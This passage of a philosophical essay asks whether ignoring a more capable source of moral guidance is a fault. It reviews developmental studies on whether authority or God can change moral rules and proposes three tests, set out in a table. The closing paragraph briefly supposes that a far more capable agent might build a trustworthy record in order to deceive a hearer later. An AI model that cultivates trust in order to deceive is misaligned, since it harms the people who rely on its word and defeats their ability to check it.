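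His student Elliot Turiel disagreed and designed a test. A researcher tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, for instance by hitting another child or calling a teacher by her first name. The researcher asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it or if it happened in another school or country, and why. Children typically said that hitting would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts. They said that calling a teacher by her first name or chewing gum in class was wrong only where there was a rule against it. Most children made this distinction by age four.

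These answers count against Kohlberg's view, but authorities can still create some duties. A teacher can make it wrong to speak without raising your hand, and can make it all right again. She can do this because she runs the classroom, so a cleverer adult with no role there could not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against confusing whether a judgment is moral with whether it is true. Turiel's test is supposed to distinguish moral judgments from, say, conventional or prudential ones, but it can't show which moral judgments are true. And philosophers have never agreed that moral judgments must have the features he tests for.

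### Whether God could make stealing right

With Larry Nucci, Turiel put similar questions to religious children, who might think that God, an authority far above any teacher, decides what is wrong. *God's Word, Religious Rules* (Nucci and Turiel, 1993) reports interviews with 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other religious rules. Nucci and Turiel also asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether God's commands could make a harmful act right, and repeated the basic study with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The children generally thought that moral rules, unlike the other religious rules, applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on God's word.

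Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, reports figures from Nucci's later account of the interviews. More than 90% of the children thought that acts such as stealing were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. The Mennonite children explained this by saying the act was hurtful or unjust in 40% of their justifications, and the Jewish children did so in 75% of theirs.

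The hardest question, which some children struggled with, was whether stealing would be right if God said to steal. Cathy, aged 10, said stealing was wrong because it hurts people but would be acceptable if God said so. Faith, aged 17, put God's law above her own judgment but was uneasy about a God who would command theft and murder. When the interviewer asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she said, "That changes the whole thing."

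Kunzman thinks her answer exposes a flaw in the question. Many believers think God is good by definition, so asking them to imagine that he commands murder amounts to asking them to imagine that their God does not exist. Kunzman adds that asking what would be wrong if God had said nothing can't show what the children would do if God *had* spoken and they disagreed with him. He concludes that their morality comes only partly from their religion.

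The first criticism is fair if the aim is to find out how believers actually decide what is right. But Faith's answer still suggests that God's goodness mattered to her. If she thought obeying God was right simply because he was God, or because he was powerful, imagining a different kind of God should not have changed anything.

In *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) asked 129 American children aged 4 to 9 whether God could make it okay to stomp on someone's foot really hard, or make germs bigger than houses. They avoided asking what God would command. They scored each answer from 1 (very sure that God couldn't) to 8 (very sure that he could). Both younger and older children tended to say that God could not change widely shared moral rules.

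The results for the older children are more revealing, because children under seven also tended to deny that God could change physical facts and may have thought that nobody could change anything so basic. Seven- to nine-year-olds scored close to the midpoint on average for physical facts, but well below it for widely shared moral rules. They also thought God was more able to change controversial rules, such as the one against stealing food for a hungry person. The children were not asked for their reasons, so some may have meant that God *would* not make cruelty right. The study also cannot show that they were correct. In DW's *Can God change how kids understand right and wrong?* (2024), Reinecke says that the work describes what people think and cannot settle whether morality comes from God.

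### Doubts about the distinction

Most of the early studies used examples of playground harms. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, gave 1,635 adults online more serious ones. In one, an officer on a cargo ship gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Participants read one version set 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal, and one set on a modern ship, with the order varied between participants. Other scenarios varied whether an authority had allowed the harm.

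People's answers often did not fit Turiel's pattern, and they judged the officer on the old ship less harshly. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests that they may have been excusing a man who sincerely followed the morality of his time, without thinking the whipping was right. That may explain some of the answers, but the survey asked whether it was "OK" for him to whip the sailor, which sounds more like a question about the act than about his guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have challenged the methods and the analysis, and that the dispute remains open.

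Another objection is that Turiel made harm, injustice and rights too central. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, seemed to treat it as a moral offence for a widow to eat fish. Turiel's group replied that these people believed fish would arouse her and lead her to offend her husband's spirit, so they thought someone would suffer. Jonathan Haidt then asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about acts such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it, and whether anyone was hurt. Many participants, especially poorer ones, still condemned such acts in moral terms.

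Religious groups also differ in whether they treat their norms as moral. In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021) asked people directly whether their judgments were moral. Mormon and Muslim participants treated their religious norms as moral, while Jewish participants did not. Hindu participants did not seem to draw the same kind of distinction. In *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, by contrast, Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018) found that Hindu and Muslim children in India tended to apply each religion's norms only to its own members, but thought it wrong for anyone to harm others.

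People in many places think that harming others is wrong whatever an authority says, at least in simple cases. They agree much less about whether disobeying a god is a moral fault when nobody gets hurt.

### Three tests

The argument so far suggests three questions about each case of not listening. The first is whether the fault would remain without the sanction. If not, the hearer may have been obliged to comply only in Hart's sense. The second is who is wronged, which matters on Darwall's account because the person wronged usually has the best claim to an explanation. The third is whether the fault would be the same if the information had come from an instrument, such as a smoke alarm. If so, the hearer's fault does not consist in defying a superior agent.

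| The failure to listen | Does the fault remain without the sanction? | Who is wronged? | Would it be the same with an instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist overrules a more accurate source out of pride | Yes | The patient | Yes |
| Someone refuses to pay $1,000 to save a hostage | No, because the hostage is then safe | The hostage | Yes |
| Someone defies an almighty God | Not if power was the only reason to obey; perhaps if they owed him obedience | Nobody, or God | Not if they owed it to God |
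| Abraham refuses to kill Isaac | There is no fault | Nobody | There is no fault |
| Someone walks away from a stranger who claims magic powers | There is no fault without better evidence | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell | There is no fault |
| People ignore the cosmic host | Yes, if they harm others | Anyone they harm | Yes |
| A voter ignores a reliable moral adviser and backs an unjust war | Yes | The war's victims | Yes, if the instrument was as reliable |

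In the hostage case, the instrument might be a gauge showing that the air in a locked vault is running out, when opening the door would cost $1,000 and save the person inside. In the case of the cosmic host, it might be a telescope showing that someone depends on a star we were about to dismantle. Bostrom's constitutive ground would also pass this test, because if cosmic norms made acts wrong, it would not matter how we learned of them.

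### Where the tests disagree

The hostage case fails the test about sanctions, although refusing to pay the ransom seems clearly wrong. The sanction falls on the hostage, so without it no one needs help. A fairer test would remove only the harm to the hearer. You would still have to pay the ransom if you were in no danger, whereas a mugger's victim has no reason to hand over her wallet once the gun is gone. Geach's charge that defying God is "insane" fails this fairer test, because he would have no reason to make it if God would not punish the defiant or deprive them of anything they wanted.

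The instrument test separates duties that the other two tests treat alike. A believer who has promised to obey God may do wrong by disobeying, even if God never punishes anyone. That fault would not exist if her instructions came from a gauge, because nobody can break a promise to a gauge. In such cases the hearer wrongs the speaker because she broke a promise, not because God is superior.

Some of Nucci and Turiel's results may reflect duties like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Orthodox Jewish children thought an authority could not change some religious rules, but did not think those rules applied to everyone else. Such rules fit neither of Turiel's categories. The children's answers would make sense if they thought their community owed God something that other people did not, as the parties to a covenant might.

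A listener can also wrong a speaker by refusing to believe her out of prejudice, which Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. If the radiologist dismissed a colleague's warning because the colleague was a woman, the radiologist would wrong both the colleague and the patient. If the warning had come from a program, she would wrong only the patient. A less capable colleague could suffer the same injustice, so it doesn't depend on the speaker being more capable than the listener.

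When nobody gets hurt, it is hard to say who was wronged. If Clifford's ship reaches port, the emigrants are no worse off, and they may never learn that the owner should have been worried. He may still have wronged them by putting them in danger. Or he may have been at fault without wronging anyone, in which case a moral failure does not need a victim. Haidt's participants who condemned harmless acts would presumably take the second view.

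It is also unclear whether a man who ignores excellent advice about his own heart fails morally. Kant thought that people have duties to themselves, including a duty to preserve their lives, so the man might be wronging himself. Marcus Singer objected in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) that whoever is owed a duty can waive it. If the man could release himself from his duty whenever he liked, it would not bind him. But he may have a daughter who depends on him, and he can't waive his duties to her.

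Comparing an agent with an instrument is fair only if the hearer has equally good reason to trust both. A gauge can be broken, but a far more capable agent with the same record might be building trust in order to deceive the hearer later. Someone who would be at fault for ignoring the gauge might therefore do nothing wrong by checking the agent's word before acting on it.
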